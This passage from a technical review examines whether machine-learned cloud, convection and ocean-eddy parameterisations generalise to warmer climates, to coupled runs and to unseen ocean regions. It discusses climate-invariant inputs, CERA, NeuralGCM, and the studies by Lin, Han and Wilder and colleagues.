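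With the rescaled inputs, longer training on the cold planet mostly improved predictions for the warm one instead of making them worse. This may be because the formulas for relative humidity and buoyancy already contain the saturation curve and the link to the surface, which left the network with less to learn and made it less likely to rely on non-causal correlations between levels. In an analysis of which inputs drive the outputs, heating at a given height depended mainly on conditions near that height when these inputs were used. A simpler analysis based on the network's gradients still found links between distant levels, so this explanation is tentative.

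The last row of the table shows that the new inputs increased the error when networks trained on the planet with continents were tested on the ocean planet. Adding dropout and batch normalisation reduced the error to 229, slightly lower than with the original inputs. The new inputs are designed for warming, and other changes in conditions may need other remedies. Some ocean schemes rescale their inputs so that the units cancel, but that does not by itself make the distributions match.

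The replacements work only if a warm column behaves like a present-day column with the same relative humidity, buoyancy and rescaled heat flux. The match can only be approximate, because the warm column contains more water. At 81% relative humidity it holds 23 g/kg of vapour instead of 18, so a storm that condenses the same share of its vapour produces over a quarter more rain. The network does not receive the actual temperature or amount of vapour, so it cannot directly account for the extra water. That may be why the network with relative humidity and buoyancy as inputs predicted too little rain throughout the warm tropics in *CERA*.

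One could correct the outputs afterwards by replacing each predicted heating rate with the value that has the same rank in the warm climate's distribution. On the +4 K ocean planet, this raised R² only from 0.58 to 0.62, even though the correction used the true warm distribution.

Predictions also became slightly worse at high latitudes, most clearly in SAM, where falling ice was part of the problem. Whether water freezes depends on the actual temperature, and the new inputs contain little information about it.

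Rescaling the inputs can help even when the training data include a warm climate. In a further experiment, networks trained on both the −4 K and the +4 K ocean planet had smaller errors with rescaled inputs in about 95% of cases. Their errors also depended less on which samples were in the training set.

### Letting a network find the inputs

Finding good replacement inputs by hand takes expertise and many failed attempts. *CERA* uses an autoencoder to learn them from atmospheric columns from present and warm climates. One network, the encoder, turns the input into a set of numbers called the latent description, and a second, the decoder, reconstructs the input from them. A third network, the predictor, estimates the tendencies and vertical transports from the latent description.

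The columns come from SAM simulations of a control climate and one 4 K warmer. Each column has a temperature and an amount of water (vapour and cloud) at 30 levels. The encoder turns the two values at each level into three numbers, two of which go to the predictor. The third is for information that differs between climates, which the decoder needs and the encoder would otherwise have to mix into the other two.

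The encoder should describe warm and control columns with the same range of numbers. To measure how far it is from doing so, *CERA* uses the earth mover's distance, the average distance over which one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. For a single quantity with $n$ samples from each climate, it is enough to sort both sets and compare them in order:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_{(i)} - z'_{(i)}\right|.$$

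If the control values are 4, 1 and 2, sorting gives 1, 2, 4. If the warm values are 3, 5 and 2, sorting gives 2, 3, 5. Values in the same position differ by 1, so the distance is 1. The distance is calculated separately for each latent number at each level, and the results are then averaged.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda_p - \lambda_E)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_E\,\mathrm{EMD},$$

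with $\lambda_p = 0.01$ and $\lambda_E = 0.0001$. The first two terms keep the description informative. An encoder that gave every column the same description would align the two climates perfectly, but its output would be useless. Reconstruction uses columns from both climates, while prediction uses only the control climate, so the method needs warm inputs but no warm outputs.

Warm inputs are much easier to get than the matching outputs, because a conventional climate model can simulate the temperature and humidity of a warmer atmosphere without resolving storms. *CERA* also suggests adding simulated warming to observed atmospheric columns. The scheme then depends on a model for the general state of the warmer atmosphere, but not for how storms respond to it.

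The average R² over five groups of outputs, covering the transport of energy and water, falling ice, freezing and melting, and the formation of rain and snow, was:

| Inputs | Control climate | +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and amount of water | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and plume buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA recovered nearly 60% of the skill lost to warming with the original inputs, and the hand-made inputs recovered a little over 40%. An autoencoder without the alignment term also beat the original inputs with every random seed, but its scores were lower and varied more than CERA's. The hand-made inputs gave the most consistent results across seeds because their definition is fixed, whereas an encoder can find a different solution in each training run.

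CERA's lead over the hand-made inputs does not hold for every set of outputs. In a second comparison, closer to the set-up of *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, the networks also predicted heating by radiation, and their outputs combined all processes into one total for energy and one for water. CERA was still best in the control climate, but at +4 K it and the hand-made inputs performed about equally. Both did far better than the original inputs.

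At +4 K, CERA matched the frequency of the most extreme rain rates, above 300 mm per day, but predicted too few events between 40 and 300 mm per day. It also lost skill in the tropical boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. The encoder processes each level separately, so it can learn something similar to relative humidity but not plume buoyancy, which compares a level with the air near the surface. The predictor takes the whole column as input, but it has to learn links between levels from control data alone. This may contribute to the weakness near the surface, although *CERA* does not test it.

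Alignment can also go wrong if warming changes how often each kind of weather occurs. Suppose 10% of columns are stormy in the control climate and 15% in the warm one. If the two sets of descriptions must match exactly, a third of the warm storms must get descriptions that belong to calm columns in the control climate. The small weight on alignment allows some mismatch, which should limit the damage in practice. The method is still safest when warming changes the temperature and humidity of each kind of weather more than its frequency.

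### Separate networks for clear and cloudy skies

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested a remedy for cases in which familiar kinds of weather occur in new proportions. The idea is that a scheme that learns clear and cloudy skies separately should still work when their proportions change. The task was much smaller than a full parameterisation. The networks predicted the sunlight absorbed by the ground and the heat radiation reaching it from above, using 12 inputs that mostly described conditions near the surface. The data were ClimSim columns from 30 to 60°N, divided by season, so the experiment did not test a warmer climate.

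Their starting point was a hand-written formula with 38 adjustable numbers. It calculates the radiation under a clear sky and under a cloudy one, and blends the two according to an estimate of cloudiness. The learned version keeps this structure but replaces the formulas with four networks, one for each combination of sky and type of radiation. For the heat radiation,

$$\hat{y} = (1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{clear}}(x) + \alpha\,f_{\text{cloudy}}(x),$$

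where $\alpha$ is the cloudiness, between 0 and 1. Each network receives only the inputs that matter physically for its task. The one for heat radiation under a clear sky, for instance, has four: relative humidity, air temperature, surface pressure and the heat radiation leaving the surface.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained each method on each season in turn, using ten random seeds, and tested it on all four seasons. Measured by relative error, the formula's accuracy fell least in unfamiliar seasons and the two ordinary networks' accuracy fell most. The four specialised networks were in between, and they were much more accurate than the formula in their training season.

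The experiment does not show which part of the design helped, because it separated the skies and restricted the inputs at the same time. The four networks also used dropout, which the plain network did not, and had about 2.1 million adjustable weights in total, compared with 8.4 million in the plain network. A plain network of the same size with the same restricted inputs would be a useful comparison.

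The plain network lost more of its accuracy than the specialised ones when the season changed, but it was more accurate to begin with and remained so in every season tested. The specialised networks would predict better only if a larger shift, such as strong warming, reversed the order, and nobody has yet tested them under such a shift.

Strong warming would also test the method's assumption that the relation within each kind of sky stays the same. A clear sky in a much warmer climate can be hotter than any clear sky in the training data, so the specialised network would still have to extrapolate. Extra CO₂ would change the relation itself, and none of the four networks receives CO₂ as an input. The method also requires someone to name the relevant regimes in advance, which is easy for clear and cloudy skies but much harder for convection, which ranges continuously from isolated showers to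 organised storms.

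## Does skill measured offline survive coupling to the climate model?

Skill measured offline often does not survive coupling. A scheme can score well on stored data and still make the climate model drift or crash within weeks, even in the climate it was trained on. A warmer climate adds unfamiliar inputs from the first time step. But at least one network trained only on today's climate has run well for ten years with the sea 4 K warmer, and it is not yet clear why it succeeded when others failed.

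### How a small error grows

In a coupled run, the host model adds each wrong tendency to its state, so the scheme's next input contains the error. If a scheme removes slightly too little vapour from a humid column, the column is slightly too moist at the next step. The error shrinks if the scheme responds to the extra vapour with extra rain. If its learned response is too weak or has the wrong sign, the column gets moister until it is unlike anything in the training data, and from then on the response is arbitrary.

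A simple equation shows what an offline score leaves out. Let $d$ be the departure of a temperature from its correct value, $\varepsilon$ a constant error in the predicted heating, and $\lambda$ the rate at which the host model and the scheme together amplify a departure (or damp it, if $\lambda$ is negative). Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} = \lambda d + \varepsilon, \qquad d(t) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\left(e^{\lambda t} - 1\right).$$

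A heating error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 K per day produces a departure that levels off at 1 K if $\lambda$ is −0.1 per day. After 30 days, the departure reaches 3 K if $\lambda$ is zero and 19 K if $\lambda$ is +0.1 per day. An offline test measures $\varepsilon$ but not $\lambda$, which depends on how the scheme's output changes when its inputs change. Training data constrain this sensitivity only weakly where the inputs vary together, so two schemes with the same offline score can behave very differently once coupled.

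It also matters whether the errors persist from one time step to the next. The networks in the next experiment have a typical offline heating error of 1.93 K per day, or 0.04 K per half-hour step. With no damping, errors of this size would add up to about 5 K over a year if they were independent, because most would cancel, and to about 700 K if they all had the same sign. The usual scores don't separate these two kinds of error.

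More data from the same simulation may not help much. The reference model keeps its columns close to realistic states, so its output contains few of the states that a network's own mistakes produce.

### Thousands of coupled runs in the training climate

Coupled results also depend heavily on luck, so a comparison of two designs needs many runs of each. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, trained 2,970 networks in nine set-ups of 330, with randomly chosen depths, widths and training settings. They coupled each one to a superparameterised model's host for one simulated year, on an ocean-covered planet in permanent southern summer. In the standard set-up, the inputs included relative humidity and the heating and moistening rates from the previous time step. The other set-ups each changed one choice. The table shows the standard set-up and five of the changes:

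| Set-up | Offline heating error (K/day) | Runs that completed the year | Median temperature error of completed runs (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 |
| Amount of vapour instead of relative humidity | 1.96 | 16.6% | 3.61 |
| No rates from the previous step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 |
| Training on absolute instead of squared errors | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 |
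| Training on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 |

Two of the changes reduced the offline error but had opposite effects once the schemes were coupled to the climate model. Training on absolute errors made crashes much rarer but the surviving runs less accurate, and removing dropout did the opposite. A study that reports only whether its runs were stable, as some earlier ones did, can therefore favour the less accurate scheme.

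Training on three climates (today's, 4 K cooler and 4 K warmer) had no detectable effect on the offline error in today's climate, but it improved both coupled measures in that same climate. This would be expected if the feedback takes the model outside its training data, because more varied data are more likely to cover the states that errors lead to. Using relative humidity, which narrows the range of inputs a network receives under warming, also prevented crashes in these runs but had no detectable effect on the temperature error.

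In the standard set-up, networks with smaller offline errors tended to have smaller coupled errors, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Without dropout, the correlation was only 0.35. Lin and colleagues also tried an offline test on data from all three climates, on the theory that a test with unfamiliar conditions would predict coupled errors better. It predicted them less well than the ordinary offline test for every set-up except the one trained on three climates. The coupled runs used only today's climate, so an offline test in a warm climate might still predict the errors of a coupled run in that climate.

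They estimate that reliably detecting the benefit of training on three climates instead of one, or the harm from a missing ozone input, would take more than 300 networks per set-up, while detecting the effect of dropout on the temperature error would take 29. Most published comparisons couple only a handful. Of all 2,970 networks, the one with the smallest temperature biases by latitude and height came from the set-up with the amount of vapour as input, which was otherwise one of the least stable. Anyone who had trained only that network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about humidity inputs.

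### The Kaggle designs after coupling

Those networks were all plain and fully connected. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* coupled more elaborate designs, namely the top five from the ClimSim competition and the earlier U-Net. Each design had five versions, with three random seeds per version, for 90 runs in total. The runs included continents and seasons, but the grid was very coarse, with cells more than 1,000 km wide near the equator. In the basic version, five of the six designs ran for five years without drift with every seed. Stability seems to have become normal in this setting, perhaps partly because all the networks used a rule that divides cloud into liquid water and ice according to temperature. An earlier study had found that this rule greatly reduced coupled errors.

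Another version added inputs, including the tendencies from earlier time steps, the large-scale forcing (the changes due to the resolved flow) and the latitude. This raised the offline scores of all six designs. After coupling, the Squeezeformer, which had the best offline scores, crashed within ten days. The ConvNeXt design had drifted badly in the basic version, but with the added inputs it had the smallest temperature errors. Nobody has a tested explanation for this. The paper suggests that designs like the Squeezeformer, which can link any level of the column to any other, may learn links that do not hold in a coupled run.

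The competition's ranking did not carry over well either. Hundreds of teams had beaten the U-Net offline, but their lead nearly vanished once the designs used the same inputs and training settings, and each was tested as a single network instead of the average of several that the teams had submitted. In coupled runs, the best result for each variable improved on the previous record by 8 to 20%, but no single network was best for every variable.

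Nearly every run, whatever the network design, had too little water vapour over the tropics and was too warm high above the poles. Offline, the networks moistened the lowest tropical air too much and the air above it too little, and the error grew with the rain rate. Such errors have the same sign at every step, so they can accumulate. They hardly depend on the design, so they probably come from something the networks had in common, such as the training data, the inputs or the loss function. The data came from a single climate, so none of the 90 runs tested how the networks perform in a warmer one.

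### The same test in an unseen warmer climate

In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained four groups of 330 fully connected networks on simulations of an ocean-covered planet with today's temperatures. They then coupled each network to the climate model for a year with the sea 4 K warmer. The first group received the amount of water vapour as an input, as the network of Rasp and colleagues had, and the second received relative humidity instead. The third received relative humidity plus north–south wind, ozone and the angle of the sun, and the fourth received relative humidity plus the tendencies from the previous time step.

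| Inputs | Runs that completed the year at +4 K |
|---|---|
| Amount of vapour | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, wind, ozone and sun angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity and previous tendencies | 14% |

Each of the three choices helped, but even in the best group more than three quarters of the runs crashed. Runs that completed the year were not always accurate. Among networks that ran in both climates, humidity errors were almost always larger in the warm one.

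The offline scores would again have been a poor guide to coupled performance. In the warm climate, the group with wind, ozone and sun angle had larger offline errors than the group with relative humidity alone, and its error variance was about a thousand times larger than in the training climate. However, more of its networks survived coupling. The group with previous tendencies produced the most accurate coupled runs, but fewer of its networks survived.

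A good coupled run in today's climate was only weak evidence of a good one at +4 K. Across all networks that completed both runs, the temperature error in one climate explained 82% of the variance in the temperature error in the other. But much of this correlation came from the first group, which performed poorly in both climates. Without that group, the explained variance fell to 40% for temperature and 25% for humidity.

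Lin and colleagues conclude that the three choices cannot replace training on several climates. The low survival rates support this conclusion, as does the physics, because rescaling humidity leaves the temperature inputs as far outside the training range as before. However, the stress test included no networks trained on several climates, so it does not measure how much better they would have done. It also did not include rescaled temperature inputs or more elaborate designs, which the paper lists as possible alternatives.

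### Ten stable years at four degrees of warming

Han, Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate design in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization* (2025). They took about 42 million samples from one year of a superparameterised model with continents, seasons and a land surface that responds to the weather. Their network has 22 layers of filters that slide along the column, with shortcuts that carry information past some layers. It predicts heating, moistening, cloud water and cloud ice. Conventional code still calculates radiation, near-surface turbulence and the land surface.

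The network takes temperature and humidity as ordinary values, not in rescaled, climate-invariant form. Its distinctive input is convective memory, which is information about what the storms in a column were doing shortly before. In a superparameterised model, the small cloud model inside each column keeps its clouds from one step to the next, so two columns with the same average temperature and humidity can behave differently if only one contains a mature storm. The network cannot receive these clouds directly. Instead, it receives traces of them in the temperature, humidity, heating, moistening, cloud water and cloud ice of the two previous steps, along with the large-scale forcing at those steps. In a coupled run, the past heating, moistening and cloud values are the network's own predictions, which gives its errors another way to return as inputs.

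Han and colleagues coupled the network to the host model for ten years with today's sea temperatures and for another ten with the sea 4 K warmer. The warm run began with a present-day atmosphere and remained stable despite the sudden change. Neither run drifted in total energy or water vapour. They used five years of the superparameterised model in each climate as the reference, and also ran the host model with its conventional schemes for comparison.

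At +4 K, the typical error (root mean square) in the map of average rainfall was 0.92 mm per day for the network and 0.89 for the conventional schemes. The network had no advantage in mean rainfall even though it had been trained on the reference model and the conventional schemes had not. It did much better than the conventional schemes on heavy rain. On the wettest 5% of days in today's climate, the reference averaged 19.5 mm per day, the network 19.7 and the conventional schemes 15.4. The network also reproduced how often each rain rate occurred in the warm tropics, including the most extreme rates.

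Relative humidity was less accurate in the upper air, where it differed from the reference by up to 50% between 400 and 200 hPa, compared with up to 30% for the conventional schemes. Lower down, the difference was mostly within 10%, although the tropical air was too dry by about 1 g/kg. The network also produced far too much cloud water below about 800 hPa at middle and high latitudes, and Han and colleagues do not know why.

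Excess cloud could matter more in a projection than it did here. Low clouds reflect sunlight and would cool the sea beneath them, but the sea temperature was fixed in these runs. Fixed sea temperatures also limit drift from other errors. If a scheme's errors changed the energy reaching the ocean by 1 W/m², a 50 m layer of water would warm or cool by about 0.15 K a year at first, or up to 1.5 K in a decade. None of the coupled tests in this section allowed the ocean to respond.

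Han and colleagues believe that their simulation is the first of its kind. *Embedding machine-learnt sub-grid variability improves climate model biases* (2024) had already described a ten-year run at +4 K using a simpler model with a learned component. But it compared the run only with the same model without that component, which shows that the two differ but not which is right. Germain and colleagues' five-year run at +4 K, also from 2025, had continents too, but its networks replaced only deep convection.

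### Does the change between climates come out right?

A projection is mainly an estimate of change, so a good simulation of the warm climate is not quite enough. Let $M_0$ and $M_w$ be the value of some quantity in the model's baseline and warm runs, $R_0$ and $R_w$ the values in the reference, and $b_0 = M_0 - R_0$ and $b_w = M_w - R_w$ the model's errors. The error in the simulated change is then

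$$(M_w - M_0) - (R_w - R_0) = b_w - b_0.$$

A model that is 1 g/kg too dry in both today's climate and the warm climate gets the change in humidity exactly right. If a model is instead 0.5 g/kg too moist today and 0.5 g/kg too dry in the warm climate, its error in each run is smaller, but it underestimates the change by 1 g/kg, which is a third of the change if the true increase is 3 g/kg.

O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest failed this test when trained only on the control climate. The corrections learned from four climates did not generally improve the simulated differences between those climates. Han and colleagues' network passed most of the test. Its changes in temperature, humidity and wind closely resembled those in the reference. The tropics warmed more aloft than at the surface, and the southern jet stream, the band of strong westerly wind, moved towards the pole as expected.

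With the network, rainfall changed in roughly the right places, but it increased somewhat too much along the tropical rain belts and decreased too little over land and the dry subtropical seas. In the reference, rainfall on the wettest days was 2.7 mm per day higher in the warm climate. The network came close to this increase except over parts of the equatorial Pacific and Indian Oceans, while the conventional schemes gave a much weaker one. However, the network overestimated the increase in the frequency of such days, which was 1.5 percentage points in the reference, 2.0 with the network and 2.1 with the conventional schemes. The network's shortage of water vapour was larger in the warm run than in the baseline, so it underestimated the total increase in vapour.

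### NeuralGCM under the same warming

The best-known hybrid model, Google's NeuralGCM, did worse when its developers first tested it at +4 K. NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with a network that estimates everything else, including radiation and the influence of the land. Its developers train the network while it is connected to the solver, so training penalises errors that build up over several steps. They train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, instead of a fine-resolution simulation.

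*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports reasonable responses when the sea is warmed by 1 or 2 K. At +4 K, the response diverged from that of physics-based models, and the simulated climate drifted. Han and colleagues report that the global surface temperature moved back towards its present-day value. Training the model in coupled form was evidently not enough to keep it in a climate outside its training data.

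Newer versions do better, but not well enough to remove the concern. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested a version whose network includes random variations and whose rainfall was trained on satellite data. They ran three 36-year simulations at +2 K and three at +4 K, and compared the results with seven physics-based models. They held the average surface pressure fixed, as the model's documentation recommends for stability.

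Average rainfall rose by 4.1% per degree of sea warming at +4 K, not far from the 3.4% in the physics-based models. But the air near the surface warmed by only 0.75 K per degree, compared with 1.05 K in the physics-based models and 0.97 K in the +2 K run. These rates imply that the first 2 K of sea warming raised the air temperature by about 1.9 K, and the next 2 K added only about 1.1 K. In separate one-year runs at +4 K, the air warmed by 0.89 K per degree. The lower value in the long runs could be due to slow drift, but the two experiments also used different baseline sea temperatures.

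Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to missing land feedbacks, since NeuralGCM has no physical land model. This may not be the whole explanation, because *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) reports that the land in NeuralGCM warmed by 3.9 K when the sea warmed by 4 K, compared with 3.8 K in a physics-based model. A different version or a shorter run may explain the discrepancy.

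The errors were more serious higher in the atmosphere. NeuralGCM cooled the air near the tropical tropopause too much and warmed the corresponding levels nearer the poles too much. Its southern jet stream moved towards the equator by 0.64 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, whereas in the physics-based models it moved towards the pole by 0.38. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training data confound two trends. Since 1979 the sea has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising CO₂ and ozone loss. NeuralGCM receives neither CO₂ nor ozone as an input, so it may have learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. Most of that cooling should not occur in a test that warms only the sea.

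*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared the newest versions and six models that replace the whole atmosphere model with a network. All were trained on ERA5 and run with sea temperatures from 1979 to 2024, then with the sea 2 K and 4 K warmer. They simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional model but diverged from one another in the warmer runs. The rules excluded CO₂ as an input because it rises steadily, so a network could use it to infer the date and learn when individual El Niños occurred. Excluding it avoids this form of overfitting but does not remove the confusion that Chen and colleagues describe.

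### Why did one network succeed where others failed?

Han and colleagues' network differed from the one that failed in 2018 in at least six ways: its memory, its design, the number of samples, the continents and seasons in its training data, its inputs, and the processes it left to conventional code. To find out which differences mattered, Han and colleagues retrained the network three times, each time with something removed, and repeated the coupled runs in both climates.

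Without memory, the model crashed after 10 days at +4 K. It also crashed in today's climate, after 28 days, with water vapour rising rapidly from the first few days, so memory was essential for stability in this model. The experiment cannot show whether memory also helps a stable network to extrapolate, because there was no stable network without memory to compare. An earlier (2023) study by the same group did find that memory improved offline predictions at +4 K.

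Evidence from other models suggests that memory is neither necessary for stability nor sufficient for extrapolation. Most of the Kaggle designs ran for years without memory. In the stress test, 86% of the networks that received previous tendencies crashed in the warm climate. Those networks were fully connected and used one past step, whereas Han and colleagues used two and included past cloud water and ice, so the comparison is not exact.

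The second retraining left out incoming sunlight, the heat radiation emitted by the surface and the share of land in each cell. The runs stayed stable for ten years, but the atmosphere was much too dry in both climates. At +4 K, average rainfall was 0.65 mm per day too high, with far too much over the tropical oceans and too little over Africa and the Amazon. These inputs improve accuracy, especially in the contrast between land and sea, but the warm run did not need them to stay stable.

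The third retraining used half the samples. Temperature errors grew at high latitudes and the westerly winds became less accurate, but accuracy hardly changed in the tropics, where warming usually reduces it most. Sample size is an unlikely explanation anyway, because Rasp and colleagues trained their network on more than three times as many samples.

None of the three experiments changed the network's design. In offline tests, the 2023 study found that filters sliding along the column helped with extrapolation. A plausible reason is that such a filter applies the same weights at every height, so it has less freedom to learn accidental links between distant levels. But offline advantages did not reliably survive coupling in the Kaggle runs, and Han and colleagues did not couple a fully connected version of their network for comparison.

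They did not test the effect of continents and seasons either. A year with real geography contains hot land, cold winters and monsoons, so its atmospheric columns vary far more than those of an ocean planet in permanent equinox. Offline results suggest that this variety reduces a network's error under warming. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, the error of a network with ordinary inputs after 8 K of warming was about three times as large on the ocean planet as on the planet with continents. But the present climate contains no columns over water 4 K warmer than today's warmest seas, so the wider range of data can explain only part of the success.

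Two other differences may matter as much. The network did not have to predict radiation, and it ran alongside a physical land model, so conventional code produced part of the response to warming. NeuralGCM's network, by contrast, has to learn radiation and the effect of land from the record of the past few decades.

The inputs also include the large-scale forcing. Over tropical seas, storms remove heat and moisture imbalances about as fast as the large-scale flow creates them. If the flow brings in enough vapour to moisten a layer by 5 g/kg per day, convection dries it by nearly the same amount, in both warm and cool climates. A network that has learned this balance can make fairly good predictions at +4 K without having learned how storms work in a warmer climate. The second and third retrainings kept these inputs, and nobody has removed only these inputs.

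Han and colleagues argue that their network has learned "the fundamental physics" behind the statistics, because their hybrid model reproduced relative humidity and the links between rain and circulation in both climates. A network that relies on the forcing and leaves much of the rest to the host model could also produce these results. Each version was also a single trained network, and in the Kaggle runs a different seed sometimes made a stable simulation crash. A fairer comparison would train this network and a fully connected one on the same ocean planet, with and without the forcing, and couple a few dozen seeds of each to the host model at +4 K. Han and colleagues note that such systematic tests would need considerable computing power. Their hybrid model simulates about five years per day on 208 processor cores, so a hundred one-year runs would take about three weeks on that hardware.

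## Do ocean eddy schemes carry over to unseen regions, resolutions and model set-ups?

Ocean eddy schemes carry over only partly. The few offline tests in a warmer ocean went well, but many schemes lose accuracy in a different current, at another depth or on another grid. They often still predict roughly the right pattern of eddy effects but get the strength wrong, which is easier to correct than a wrong pattern.

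Eddies move momentum around and feed some of their energy back into larger currents. A model with a 1/4° grid (cells roughly 25 km wide) resolves only the larger eddies, and the friction that keeps it numerically stable drains energy from those. Most learned eddy schemes therefore predict the missing acceleration. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the horizontal velocity and a bar stands for averaging onto the coarse grid, this acceleration is

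$$\mathbf{S} = (\bar{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\nabla)\bar{\mathbf{u}} - \overline{(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}},$$

which is the subgrid term $\Pi$ for momentum. Each part is a product of two velocities, so if all currents became 10% faster, $\mathbf{S}$ would grow by 21%.

Warming may add few velocities that a global training set lacks. Today's ocean already contains everything from fast jets to almost still deep water, and currents have no counterpart of the Clausius–Clapeyron relation that would speed them up by a fixed percentage per degree of warming. But as the climate warms, the surface heats up faster than the depths, which changes the typical size of eddies, and currents can shift or weaken. A scheme that receives only velocities has no direct information about how temperature changes with depth.

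### Early tests in other regions and a warmer ocean

Bolton and Zanna (2019), in *Applications of Deep Learning to Ocean Data Inference and Subgrid Parameterization*, tested whether networks trained in one region of an ocean work in others. They used a simulated square basin 3,840 km wide, in which wind drives two large gyres separated by a strong eastward jet resembling the Gulf Stream. They trained separate convolutional networks on the jet near the western boundary, a calmer area near the eastern boundary and the centre of the southern gyre. They then applied each network to the whole basin in a later year.

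The jet network reproduced both the pattern and the strength of the eastward forcing in the jet. The eastern network's predictions there had a correlation above 0.9 with the true forcing but were only about half as strong. The gyre network's predictions were about ten times too weak.

The jet network had faults too. Near the eastern boundary, where the true forcing is almost zero, its predictions had zero or negative correlation with that forcing. It also added eastward momentum to the whole basin, whereas the true forcing only moves momentum from place to place. Uncorrected, this surplus would speed up the water by about 0.95 m/s in a year, more than the average speed at the core of the jet. Such a surplus can arise when eddies add momentum in the training region and the network applies that gain everywhere. Bolton and Zanna found that they could make their networks conserve momentum over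 the basin with little loss of accuracy.

The same network also did well in simulations with higher viscosity and different winds. However, higher viscosity makes a flow less turbulent, and only one of the winds was stronger than the training wind, by an eighth. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the network would perform in flows more energetic than those in its training data.

In *Stochastic-Deep Learning Parameterization of Ocean Momentum Forcing*, Guillaumin and Zanna (2021) used a more realistic ocean. They trained a network on surface currents from four regions of CM2.6, a global climate model with a 0.1° ocean grid. Without retraining, the network did well in offline tests across the global ocean and in a climate with more CO₂.

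Gultekin, Subel and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Deep Learning Parameterizations for Ocean Subgrid Eddy Forcing*, confirmed the CO₂ result with networks trained at pre-industrial concentrations. Their test data came from years 60 to 80 of a CM2.6 run in which CO₂ rose by 1% a year until it doubled after 70 years. Depth was a bigger obstacle than CO₂, as networks trained at the surface had difficulty deeper down and those trained below 55 m did not work reliably at the surface. Training on the whole ocean surface instead of the four regions improved accuracy substantially, especially near the poles.

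These results support the idea that warming shifts velocities less than humidity. But a gradual doubling of CO₂ typically warms the surface in climate models by about 2 K, half the warming in most tests of atmospheric schemes. Both studies also used the same climate model, so they are not two independent confirmations.

### Four regions in fifteen combinations

Wilder, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) examined what two regions must have in common for a network trained in one to work in the other, in *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy*. Their network predicts the kinetic energy of eddies that a 1/4° grid cannot resolve. A conventional scheme could use this energy to calculate how strongly eddies transport heat and salt. The network has three inputs: the spin of the flow relative to the Earth's rotation (its normalised vorticity), the kinetic energy of the larger-scale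 flow, and the ratio of a typical eddy length to the grid spacing.

Wilder and colleagues used data from an idealised Atlantic simulated on a 1/16° grid, with ten years for training and one each for validation and testing. They chose four regions in its southern half: a strong jet, a calmer region downstream of it, a high-latitude gyre and a quiet subtropical gyre. They trained a network on each of the 15 possible combinations of these regions. The network trained on all four predicted the average map of eddy energy in each region with an R² of about 0.95, and departures from that average with an R² of mostly 0.8 to 0.9.

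The network trained only on the jet did about as well in the jet as the one trained on all four regions, but scored only 0.39 in the downstream region. It reproduced the downstream region's average map fairly well, with an R² of 0.75, so it mainly missed how the eddies changed over time. Adding the quiet subtropical gyre to the training data raised the downstream score to 0.79, as high as that of a network trained on the downstream region and the two gyres.

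Training on the nearly still downstream region as well as the jet helped the network predict the livelier subtropical gyre, probably because the network had to interpolate more and extrapolate less. The downstream region includes some conditions, such as weak currents, that are rare in the jet but common in the gyre. Adding the downstream region also doubled the number of training maps, but extra maps of the jet alone would not have supplied the missing conditions.

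Networks trained without data from the jet failed there, with one exception discussed later. No other region has eddies as intense, so both the inputs and the correct outputs were outside the training range. The network trained on the other three regions still got the structure of the eddy field roughly right. Wilder and colleagues scaled all inputs using the mean and spread of the jet data, which gave every network a little information about the jet, but not enough to prevent these failures.

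They suggest that the failure in the jet could indicate how a network would behave in a warmer climate. For a scheme trained on the whole ocean, the failure is probably too pessimistic a guide, because warming is unlikely to turn a quiet gyre into a strong jet. It is more relevant to a scheme trained on a few regions and then used everywhere.

Finally, they took the network trained on all four regions and tested it on a jet in the northern half of the basin, which they had withheld completely. Daily R² ranged from 0.26 to 0.9. It fell during the first 100 days, when the eddies were weak, and had recovered by about day 150, when the eddies had almost twice as much energy. Part of the drop may have occurred only because the target varied less, but a separate measure of how well the maps matched also fell. The southern jet lacks this seasonal cycle, so the network had little opportunity to learn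 it.

### A target that means something different elsewhere

The jet network also failed in the high-latitude gyre, where it predicted too much eddy energy almost everywhere. The gyre's inputs overlapped with the jet's about as much as the downstream region's did, so unfamiliar inputs are not an obvious explanation. Wilder and colleagues attribute the failure to how they defined the target.

They separated small eddies from the larger flow with a filter and counted only the energy at scales smaller than the filter length. For this length they used either the grid spacing or the typical eddy length, whichever was smaller:

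| Region | Spacing of the 1/4° grid (km) | Typical eddy length (km) | Filter length (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | 20.4 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| Downstream | 19.6 | 31.2 | 19.6 |
| Subtropical gyre | 26.3 | 88.7 | 26.3 |
| High-latitude gyre | 13.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

In three regions, the target was all the energy that the coarse grid misses. In the high-latitude gyre, it was only the energy at scales below 9.3 km, a smaller amount. This change in the target is concept shift, so extra data from the jet would not have helped.

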